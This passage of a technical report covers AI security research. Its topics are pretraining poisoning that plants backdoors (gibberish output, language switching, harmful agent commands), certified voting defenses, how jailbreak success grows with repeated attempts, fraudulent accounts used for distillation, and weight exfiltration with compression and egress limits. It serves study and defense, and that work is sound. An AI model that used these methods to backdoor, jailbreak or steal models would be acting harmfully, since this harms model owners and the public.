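*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that 250 documents can be enough in every row. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of these four sizes from scratch. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, because some of the smaller models got half or double the usual amount of text. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write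 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For this behavior, the models' capacity to withstand poisoning was therefore between 100 and 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Two further experiments separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

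One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which makes up for the extra clean text. Another may be that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to ignore it.

Diluting poisoned documents with clean data still helps against some attacks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's general quality falls further as the share of corrupted text grows. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of one attack, which spreads a faint bias over many examples, also depends on that share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to add more corrupted text as the training set grows, while one who wants a single backdoor apparently does not.

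### Harder behaviors and larger models

Souly and colleagues used pretraining backdoors that trigger simple behaviors, such as writing gibberish or switching languages. They did not test whether these backdoors survive later safety training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex backdoor, which made an AI agent issue a harmful command on its user's computer. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put each one through three stages of clean training. The backdoor survived those stages when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. When given the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests.

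With the other trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 reduced the attack's success rate from 20% of requests to 1.4%, though each figure comes from a single model. The training set stayed the same size, so the drop could be due to the smaller number of poisoned documents or to their smaller share of the data. Still, the result suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every behavior. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *SilentCall* that the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded in fine-tuning, but that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

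Evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the retained backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead planted a preference for one company over a rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A backdoor may last longer because later training never includes its trigger, whereas a general preference affects many ordinary answers.

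The largest model that any of these groups has pretrained on poisoned data dates from 2025 and has 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are far larger, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant for them is an extrapolation. Until larger models are tested, relying on dilution would be unwise, because it gave no protection over the range that researchers have tested.

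### Shards and votes

A different method gives a margin that the owner can prove. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate shards, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one shard and at most one vote.

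One changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, it stays ahead after any k additions or removals of training examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version is removed from one shard and the new version may be assigned to another.

Suppose 101 models vote on whether an email is spam, and "spam" wins 70 to 31. The lead is 39, or 2 × 19 + 1, so k is 19. If an attacker adds 19 examples and each flips one vote, "spam" still wins 51 to 50. With 20, it could lose 50 to 51. The proof therefore covers up to 19 added examples, or 9 altered ones.

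Even if all 101 models agree, the proof covers only 50 added documents (k = 50). An owner who wants a proof against 250 needs at least 501 shards and a unanimous vote.

The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a shard's vote. Real attacks usually need many examples to change one model, so the defense can probably withstand more poisoned examples than the proof guarantees. The 2023 paper *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that the method also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data. As with the certificates for images, the protected answer can still be wrong.

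This margin grows with the training set. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a task, 100,000 examples can be split into 100 shards and a million into 1,000. Harder tasks need larger shards, which leaves fewer votes. Levine and Feizi could protect at least half of their test pictures against more than 500 added examples when the task was reading handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

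*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. Other proofs, such as those in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), calculate how far poison could push a single model during training, without using voting. An exact version, described in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), has so far worked only for small linear models.

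### Voting on text

Generated text is harder to protect than a label because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. A single changed vote early in a sentence can alter everything that follows. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* by having the models vote on each token before moving on to the next.

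The certificates cover two properties, stability and validity. Stability means the attacker can't change any token in a stretch of text. Validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, although harmless wording may change. Validity is easier to guarantee because the attacker has to win enough votes for one specific output.

In the larger of their two main tests, where a model had to choose the right software tool for a request, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards of 100. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

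Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163.

The other test used data on which answers people prefer, divided into only 20 shards. The table gives the results for the smallest of three models, which had about a billion parameters.

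| Added or removed examples (k) | Answers whose first token cannot change | Average number of tokens that cannot change | Average number of tokens before a given harmful answer becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 70% | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 46% | 0.5 | 9.2 |

These guarantees cover fewer tokens than a normal answer, which may run to hundreds. Voting did better against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the examples. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the 20 voting models. The lower rate is encouraging, but 10% is far more poison than any k in the table, so there is no guarantee that it would hold against a better attack.

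A bigger gap is that the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models in the first test started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. To close this gap, an owner would have to pretrain each voting model on a separate shard of the pretraining data. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 501 shards leaves about 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train models with 26 million parameters each, instead of a single model with 13 billion.

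### Who can add a document

The limit k is real only if something other than the proof restricts how many examples an attacker can get into the training set.

Publishing on the open web is cheap. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for about $60 by buying expired web domains that the collections still pointed to. The smaller collection has 400 million images, so the attacker could have poisoned 40,000 of them for less than a fifth of a cent each.

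Getting a page into a text collection is less certain, because developers discard most of what they download. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training set. Comment sections appear on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of planted comments survive the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those pass the later filters, so the combined chance is about 0.13%. Planting text in advertisements does not work, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

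At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would accept a comment. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. If the attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data for the 13-billion-parameter model, or 155,000 documents, the same calculation would give about 120 million pages. The attack became practical because the required number of documents fell to 250.

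The estimate comes from simulated comments and only one set of filters, and real sites may block automated posting. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in 2025 but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

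Filters are a poor substitute for limits on access. When an attack needs only 250 documents, the attacker can overcome a filter that catches 99% of them by publishing 100 times as many. Filters also tend to check a document's form more than its truth. Zhang and colleagues tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that deliberately feeds errors to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. About two-thirds of the code samples they checked by hand had defects, but 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filter, nearly the same share as for real code. The attack that Draganov and colleagues tested survived even filters whose designers knew exactly how it worked.

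Poison Fountain also shows why an owner can't rely on counting websites. Many websites can forward crawlers to the same service, and its developer can change what all of them deliver at once. A single attacker with the same arrangement could look like hundreds of independent publishers. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, stored only 14 documents from the service's own feed. These probably do little harm, because their errors vary and don't teach one trigger.

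Curated sources are not always safer. Wikipedia has editors and rules, but anyone can edit it, and Souly and colleagues cite an older estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text. That would have been 0.27% of the data in one common training set, more than the 0.1% that earlier studies assumed. Licensed books and a company's own records are much easier to control, because an outsider has to get past a publisher or an employee to add anything.

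Few developers could pretrain on such sources alone. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large public training set, and all the documents in two others. Graf and colleagues suggest more modest limits, such as removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and persuading websites to require accounts and restrict how fast people can post. These measures make poisoning harder, but none sets a firm limit on how much an attacker can poison.

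Fine-tuning data is easier to control, because developers use much less of it and often pay people to write it. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors. An owner who knows who wrote each example can adapt the voting method by putting all of a contractor's work in the same shard. The proof then holds up to a certain number of malicious contractors, instead of a certain number of poisoned examples.

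Suppose 500 contractors write 100 examples each, and each contractor's examples go into a separate shard. If the models trained on these shards vote 400 to 100 for an answer, the lead is 300, so no group of 149 contractors can change the result, however many bad examples they write. Recruiting 150 people in secret is much harder than writing 150 documents. The owner still has to check identities, because one person with 150 accounts could do as much damage as 150 contractors.

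## Repeated attempts to jailbreak hosted models

Most people use AI models through a website or an app, while the owner keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The owner of a model hosted this way trains it to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and may run separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help that these safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on a range of forbidden requests.

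The load on a hosted model's safeguards is the number of attempts an attacker makes and the quality of each one. The model's owner receives every attempt and can stop answering, whereas a developer who trains on web pages rarely knows who wrote them. A bank can also stop accepting guesses at a PIN, but a failed jailbreak is harder to recognize than a wrong PIN because it can look like an ordinary question.

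### How success grows with the number of attempts

Language models' output is partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate at N, the share of forbidden requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

Suppose each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all N attempts fail is then (1 − p)^N, which soon becomes tiny as N grows. The table gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

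| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The share of requests that have never got through after N attempts is roughly the share whose chance of success per attempt is below 1 in N. After 100 attempts, for example, almost all requests with a chance well above 1 in 100 have got through, and almost all those with a chance well below 1 in 100 have not. After 1,000 attempts, the dividing line is 1 in 1,000.

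How quickly that share shrinks depends on how many requests are nearly but not quite safe. Suppose that 40% of the requests with a chance below 1 in 100 also have a chance below 1 in 1,000, that 40% of those have a chance below 1 in 10,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then leaves 40% of the remaining requests. For large N, the success rate at N is approximately

1 − C·N^(−a),

where C and a are constants. A tenfold increase in attempts leaves a fraction 10^(−a) of the remaining requests, which is 40% if a is 0.4 and 10% if a is 1. A small a means that many requests have a tiny chance of getting through, so the success rate climbs slowly.

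Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived this law by assuming that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. John Hughes and colleagues had seen the pattern in experiments in 2024. It was puzzling at first because each request on its own should follow the much faster formula behind the table. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that single requests do follow the faster formula and proved that the average follows the slower law only if the chances thin out toward zero in the way described above. One small model didn't fit the law because every request got through within the attempts the researchers made.

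In a hypothetical model with a = 0.4, 20% of forbidden requests get through within 100 attempts and 80% remain blocked. Increasing the attempts a hundredfold, to 10,000, multiplies the blocked share by 100^(−0.4), or about 0.16. That reduces it to 13%, so 87% of the requests get through. If the model's owner could limit every attacker to 100 attempts per request, the success rate would stay at 20%.

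The simple law predicts somewhat too high a success rate when even the easiest requests rarely get through, as in this example. Feng and colleagues' correction for such cases lowers the prediction for 10,000 attempts to about 82%.

Feng and colleagues tested the law with 159 forbidden requests, three kinds of attack and two models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts as its true chance, was off by 12 points. This method gives any request that failed all 100 times a zero chance of success in later attempts.

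The constants apply to one combination of attack, model and set of requests, so an owner can't measure them once and rely on them afterward. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate at 1,000 attempts ranged from 75% to almost 100% depending on the attack. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

### Requests that never get through

Under the law, no request is completely safe, because the predicted success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Experiments from July 2026 cast doubt on this. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests against three small models protected by a published defense. On the three models, 33, 78 and 85 of the requests failed on every attempt. Without the defense, the same attack failed on only 3 to 5 requests.

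Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict what more attempts would achieve. They used the formula from Feng and colleagues, but added a group of requests that can never get through. The result did not match the data it was based on. For the weakest model, it gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts, where the measured rate was 67%. It predicted 64.5% at 1,000 attempts, which is still below the rate measured at 100. Some requests got through on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single beta distribution could not describe both. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about what happens beyond 100 attempts.

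The prediction would change a lot if some requests could never get through. The table continues the invented example with the simple law. In the last column, half of all requests can never get through, and the law applies only to the rest.

| Attempts per request | Success rate if every request can get through | Success rate if half never can |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 38% |
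| 10,000 | 87% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 48% |

Testing each request 100 times is a poor way to find out which column is right. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of jailbreaking the model on each try will fail all 100 tries 99% of the time, so it will usually look the same as a safe one.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made far more attempts, 10,000 per request, on small open models. The exponent a rose with the number of attempts instead of staying constant, so the success rate climbed faster than the simple law predicts. Yet under the stricter ways of judging the answers, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded. Most of these tests used access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted model don't have, so they are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how many attempts a real attacker would need.

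The measured success rate depends heavily on the judging, which researchers leave to other AI models because nobody can read millions of answers by hand. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same requests unchanged succeeded 100% of the time according to a check that looks only for phrases of refusal, 50% according to a stricter judge, and about 42% according to an informal review by people. When people checked a sample of answers for Biroli, they agreed with 14% of one automated judge's verdicts that an answer was harmful and 79% of another's.

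A judge's errors also build up with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1 harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, after 1,000 attempts at each request it will mark 63% of requests as successfully jailbroken, even for a model that never gives harmful help.

The prediction for 10,000 attempts could therefore be much too high, or somewhat too low. An owner who can enforce a limit of 100 attempts doesn't need the prediction, because the owner can test 100 attempts directly. But the test has to count how often at least one attempt in a series succeeds. On one model, a defense that stopped 99.8% of the individual attempts made by Zhang and colleagues still let 12 of the 100 requests through at least once. Another defense stopped only 95.6% of attempts but let 10 requests through.

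The test also has to use attackers who learn. The law assumes that each attempt is as good as the last, but a person who studies the refusals can make the next attempt better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with automated attackers that change their approach in response to the model's answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards that protect the model in normal use, so the test measures only part of the defense.

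### Margin in hours of expert time

The number of attempts is a poor measure of their quality. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the margin by how long an expert must work to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's, roughly 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

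The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model resembles a safe's rating, which is also a measure of how long it can resist an attack. But a burglar has to spend that time on every safe, while anyone who learns a universal jailbreak can use it on the same model until the owner blocks it. The expert needed only 10 minutes for the earlier system because somebody had already published a working jailbreak, but had to invent a new one for the later system.

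Seven hours is a real improvement, but it is still less than a long working day. At, say, $200 an hour, an expert would cost about $1,400. That will stop few attackers who can hire one, so the protection comes mainly from the shortage of people with the skill. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also cautions that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

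The margin for one kind of request may not apply to another. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers took about 5 hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse, compared with about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Simple, widely available jailbreaks also worked on some recent systems. The institute attributes these gaps mostly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. In its data, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so better models are not automatically safer.

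Later results are similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. Another leading model's safeguards thus lasted less than a day, though this does not mean that safeguards became weaker after the 7-hour result, because these requests concerned hacking instead of biology.

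For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. But Penligent, a security company, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

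OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 5 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success against Sol, and 26 against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards add protection, but the calculation shows why a model with a high refusal rate still needs a limit on attempts.

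Automated search reduces the expert time needed to find a jailbreak, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. However, automated search may require many more attempts. In one of the institute's tests, according to The Star, testers sent thousands of automated prompts to a single system. A hosted model's owner can see that many prompts, though not the time an expert spends thinking.

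### What stops an attacker from trying again

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat attempts as a scarce resource when they compare attacks. Commercial services limit how many requests a customer can send and how quickly. Repeated attacks may also lead to warnings, restrictions or the loss of the account.

A rate limit slows an attacker but does not cap the total number of attempts. Someone who can make 100 attempts a day can make 10,000 in 100 days. Price is an even weaker limit. At 1 cent per attempt, 10,000 attempts cost $100. A model owner who raised the price enough to deter attackers would lose most ordinary customers first.

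Bans can limit an attacker's total number of attempts, even if the owner is unlikely to detect any single failed attempt. Suppose each attempt carries a 5% chance that the owner notices it and closes the account. The attacker then gets 20 attempts on average and has less than a 1% chance of reaching 100.

Honest users also trigger the detection of jailbreak attempts, which limits how sensitive the model's owner can make it. A nurse may ask about lethal doses, and a security engineer may ask how a piece of malware works. If the owner wrongly closes an account after 1 in every 10,000 harmless messages, a user who sends 1,000 messages a year has about a 10% chance of losing the account that year. Among a million such users, about 95,000 would lose their accounts. A bank can block a card after three wrong PINs because customers rarely make that many mistakes, but a chatbot's owner can't safely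 close accounts after three refusals, because many honest users will receive that many.

OpenAI's approach with Astra includes a milder response than closing an account. When OpenAI considers an account high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests about hacking, and the monitoring systems check more of the surrounding context. An honest user flagged by mistake then loses some help rather than the whole account, but an attacker also keeps access and can continue trying to get past the stricter safeguards. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems.

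Owners can also fix the weaknesses that attackers find. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that testers report, blocks them and tests again, so an attacker who relied on one of them has to start over. This is a large advantage of hosting a model, but the owner has to learn about the jailbreak first and cannot take back a dangerous answer that the attacker has already saved.

None of these limits applies to practice on other models. Feng and colleagues tested an attack from a system trained against a freely downloadable model, whose owner cannot count attempts. The attack still got 75% of requests past the safeguards of GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. An attacker who first practices on another model may make better attempts on the hosted one and need fewer of them.

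### One attacker with many accounts

A limit on each account restricts an attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem. With a limit of 100 attempts per account, an attacker with 100 accounts can make 10,000 attempts. In the invented example, that raises the success rate from 20% to 87% without any account exceeding its limit. Even if the owner bans each account after an average of 20 attempts, the attacker needs only about 500 accounts to make 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 at $2 each.

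In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said they did this to copy Claude's abilities through a method called distillation. A company sends a model many questions, for example about programming, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The company never obtains the original weights, but its model can acquire some of the same skills.

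Copying a model is hard to stop one account at a time because the individual questions are mostly harmless. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in legitimate use. A limit of 100 exchanges per account would have angered ordinary customers, and the companies could have avoided it by using 160,000 accounts. According to Anthropic, one network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

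To be useful, the limit therefore has to apply to each attacker, so the owner has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. Anthropic looked for signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Attackers can hide these signs by using separate cards and irregular schedules, but this still helps the owner because attackers then have to spend money and effort on every account.

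The same accounts would be even more useful for jailbreaking. If each of 24,000 accounts made 100 attempts, the total would be 2.4 million, 240 times as many as Biroli made for each request. An owner who finds and closes most of the accounts can spoil an attempt to copy a model, which takes millions of answers, but the remaining accounts may be enough for a jailbreak, which needs to succeed only once.

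Identity checks raise the cost of each account. Suppose a false identity that passes a check costs $50. An attacker who wants 100 accounts for a jailbreak pays $5,000, while a company that wants 24,000 accounts to copy a model pays $1.2 million. The checks therefore hinder copying more than jailbreaking, although $1.2 million may still be a good price for abilities that would cost far more to develop. Identity checks also burden every honest customer, and they do little against someone who buys access from a reseller or steals accounts that have already passed.

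An owner can check identities much more carefully if only a few people need access. OpenAI initially opened Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a program for people who defend computer systems. An attacker can't get into such a group by opening a thousand cheap accounts, though one dishonest member could misuse the access. But if ordinary accounts reach the same model, an attacker can try to jailbreak it there, and the restriction protects no better than the safeguards on those accounts. To remove that route, the owner would have to give the public a model that lacks the dangerous abilities.

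## Theft of model weights through a limited connection

An attacker who steals a hosted model's weights can run the model on other computers, where the model's owner can't count attempts or close accounts. But the attacker first has to get a very large file out of the owner's data center. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, noted that the weights of leading models already took up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and would probably grow.

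The large size of model weights helps protect them, because a network connection can carry only so much data in a day, just as a truck can carry only so much explosive. The load is the number of bytes the thief has sent out, and the theft succeeds when those bytes make up a complete, usable copy. If the connection is slow enough, the owner has time to notice the theft and stop it.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that its more than 100 security controls included preliminary egress limits, which cap how much data may leave the secured systems that hold its model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company's systems. The announcement gave no figure for the limits.

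A company that sells access to a model can't set the limit below what its customers need. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

### Theft time

The time a theft takes, in days, is

T = (size of the weights after compression) / (data the thief can use per day).

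*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) combines a formula of this kind with a chance p that the owner detects the thief on any given day. The thief's chance of going undetected for T days is then (1 − p)^T.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and its servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If a thief who controls the servers could use all of that traffic, the theft would take 1 day. With a 1% chance of detection per day, the thief would have a 99% chance of escaping detection.

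The owner can reduce the share of the traffic that a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by checking the model's answers against those of a trusted copy. The random numbers that a model uses to choose its words all follow from a starting number called a seed. The owner records the seed for every answer, and a separate server reruns a random sample of requests with the same model and seed. The two answers should be almost identical, though they can differ slightly because computer chips round numbers differently. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to keep any changes to the answers within that small variation.

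On one model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the usable share of the traffic to less than 0.5%. In the example, the thief can then steal less than 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft takes more than 200 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Brown and colleagues reported compressing a small model's weights by a factor of 16 with little loss of quality. If the 1-terabyte model can be compressed equally well, the thief has to send only 62.5 gigabytes, which takes 12.5 days. The last row of the table uses a much higher compression factor, which they consider possible for larger models.

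| Defense and compression | Theft time | Chance of escape if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking, no compression | 1 day | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Checking, no compression | 200 days | 82% | 13% | almost 0 |
| Checking, 16-fold compression | 12.5 days | 99% | 88% | 27% |
| Checking, 160-fold compression | 1.25 days | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

If the daily chance of detection is 1%, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 13% to 88%. To bring it back to 13%, the owner would have to cut outgoing traffic from 1,000 gigabytes a day to about 62, or raise the daily chance of detection to about 15%.

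The least certain number in this calculation is p, because an owner can measure the traffic and the size of the weights but can only estimate how likely the security team is to notice an intruder it has not encountered before. Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1%, reasoning that a thief would adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, even a theft lasting 200 days would probably succeed.

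The formula also treats p as fixed, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active thief may be easier to detect. Suppose a thief works at half speed and takes 400 days instead of 200. If this halves the daily chance of detection to 0.5%, the chance of escape stays at 13%. If it cuts the daily chance to 0.25%, the chance of escape rises to 37%. A thief can therefore improve the odds of escape by working slowly if the alarm reacts only to heavy traffic. But a model that takes years to steal may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

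Rinberg and colleagues also warn that the weights could leak too fast for anyone to react. If 10,000 servers each send out a different ten-thousandth of the weights, all the weights get out even though no single server sends much. An egress limit therefore has to apply to the total sent by all the servers.

### How much can a thief compress the weights?

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, typically by a factor of up to four. They can't compress them much more because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress a model further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it afterward with some extra training.

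Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used about 1 billion tokens of text, around 0.01% of the model's original training data. The compressed weights used 1.15 bits per parameter instead of 16, a compression factor of about 14 rather than the 16 given in the paper.

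A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. Compressing it by a factor of about 5 cut its score from 70.5% to 65.5%, and compressing it by a factor of about 10 cut the score to 48.5%. But the researchers repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as much text, so a longer repair might have recovered more.

Researchers found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed very close to the originals even after 160-fold compression, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Nobody has shown 16-fold compression on a model as large as today's leading ones, but an owner would be unwise to assume this is impossible. In 2024, RAND advised anyone setting a limit on outgoing data to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size, and preferably smaller still.

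The kind of output a model produces can matter even more than compression. Brown and colleagues made rough estimates for a model the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters taking up 3.6 terabytes. They assumed that the thief receives data through 200,000 fake accounts and can use a tenth of what those accounts receive, with no checking against a trusted copy. Their assumptions give these theft times:

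| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and 1 image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The number of accounts is at the high end, about eight times the 24,000 that Anthropic said three companies had used to copy its models' abilities. Even so, the table shows how a new product can make an existing limit ineffective. A company that adds video to its chatbot has to let far more data out, and a thief benefits from the extra traffic. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images, speech and video on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights need to send out only text.

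They also tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They continually rearranged the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but this failed because a thief can undo the rearrangement. The most successful measure was a hidden mark that records when and where the owner stored each copy, which helps the owner trace a theft but doesn't limit what a thief can take. The mark takes a fraction of a second to add and survived further training, though they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

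### Catching a slow leak

Checking answers against a trusted copy protects the weights only if somebody acts on the results, and honest servers produce mismatches too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers. An alarm that reacted to every mismatch would therefore flag many honest answers.

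Their method, published in October, adds up evidence over many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes, then checks for an excess. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided honest traffic remains similar to the traffic used to set up the alarm.

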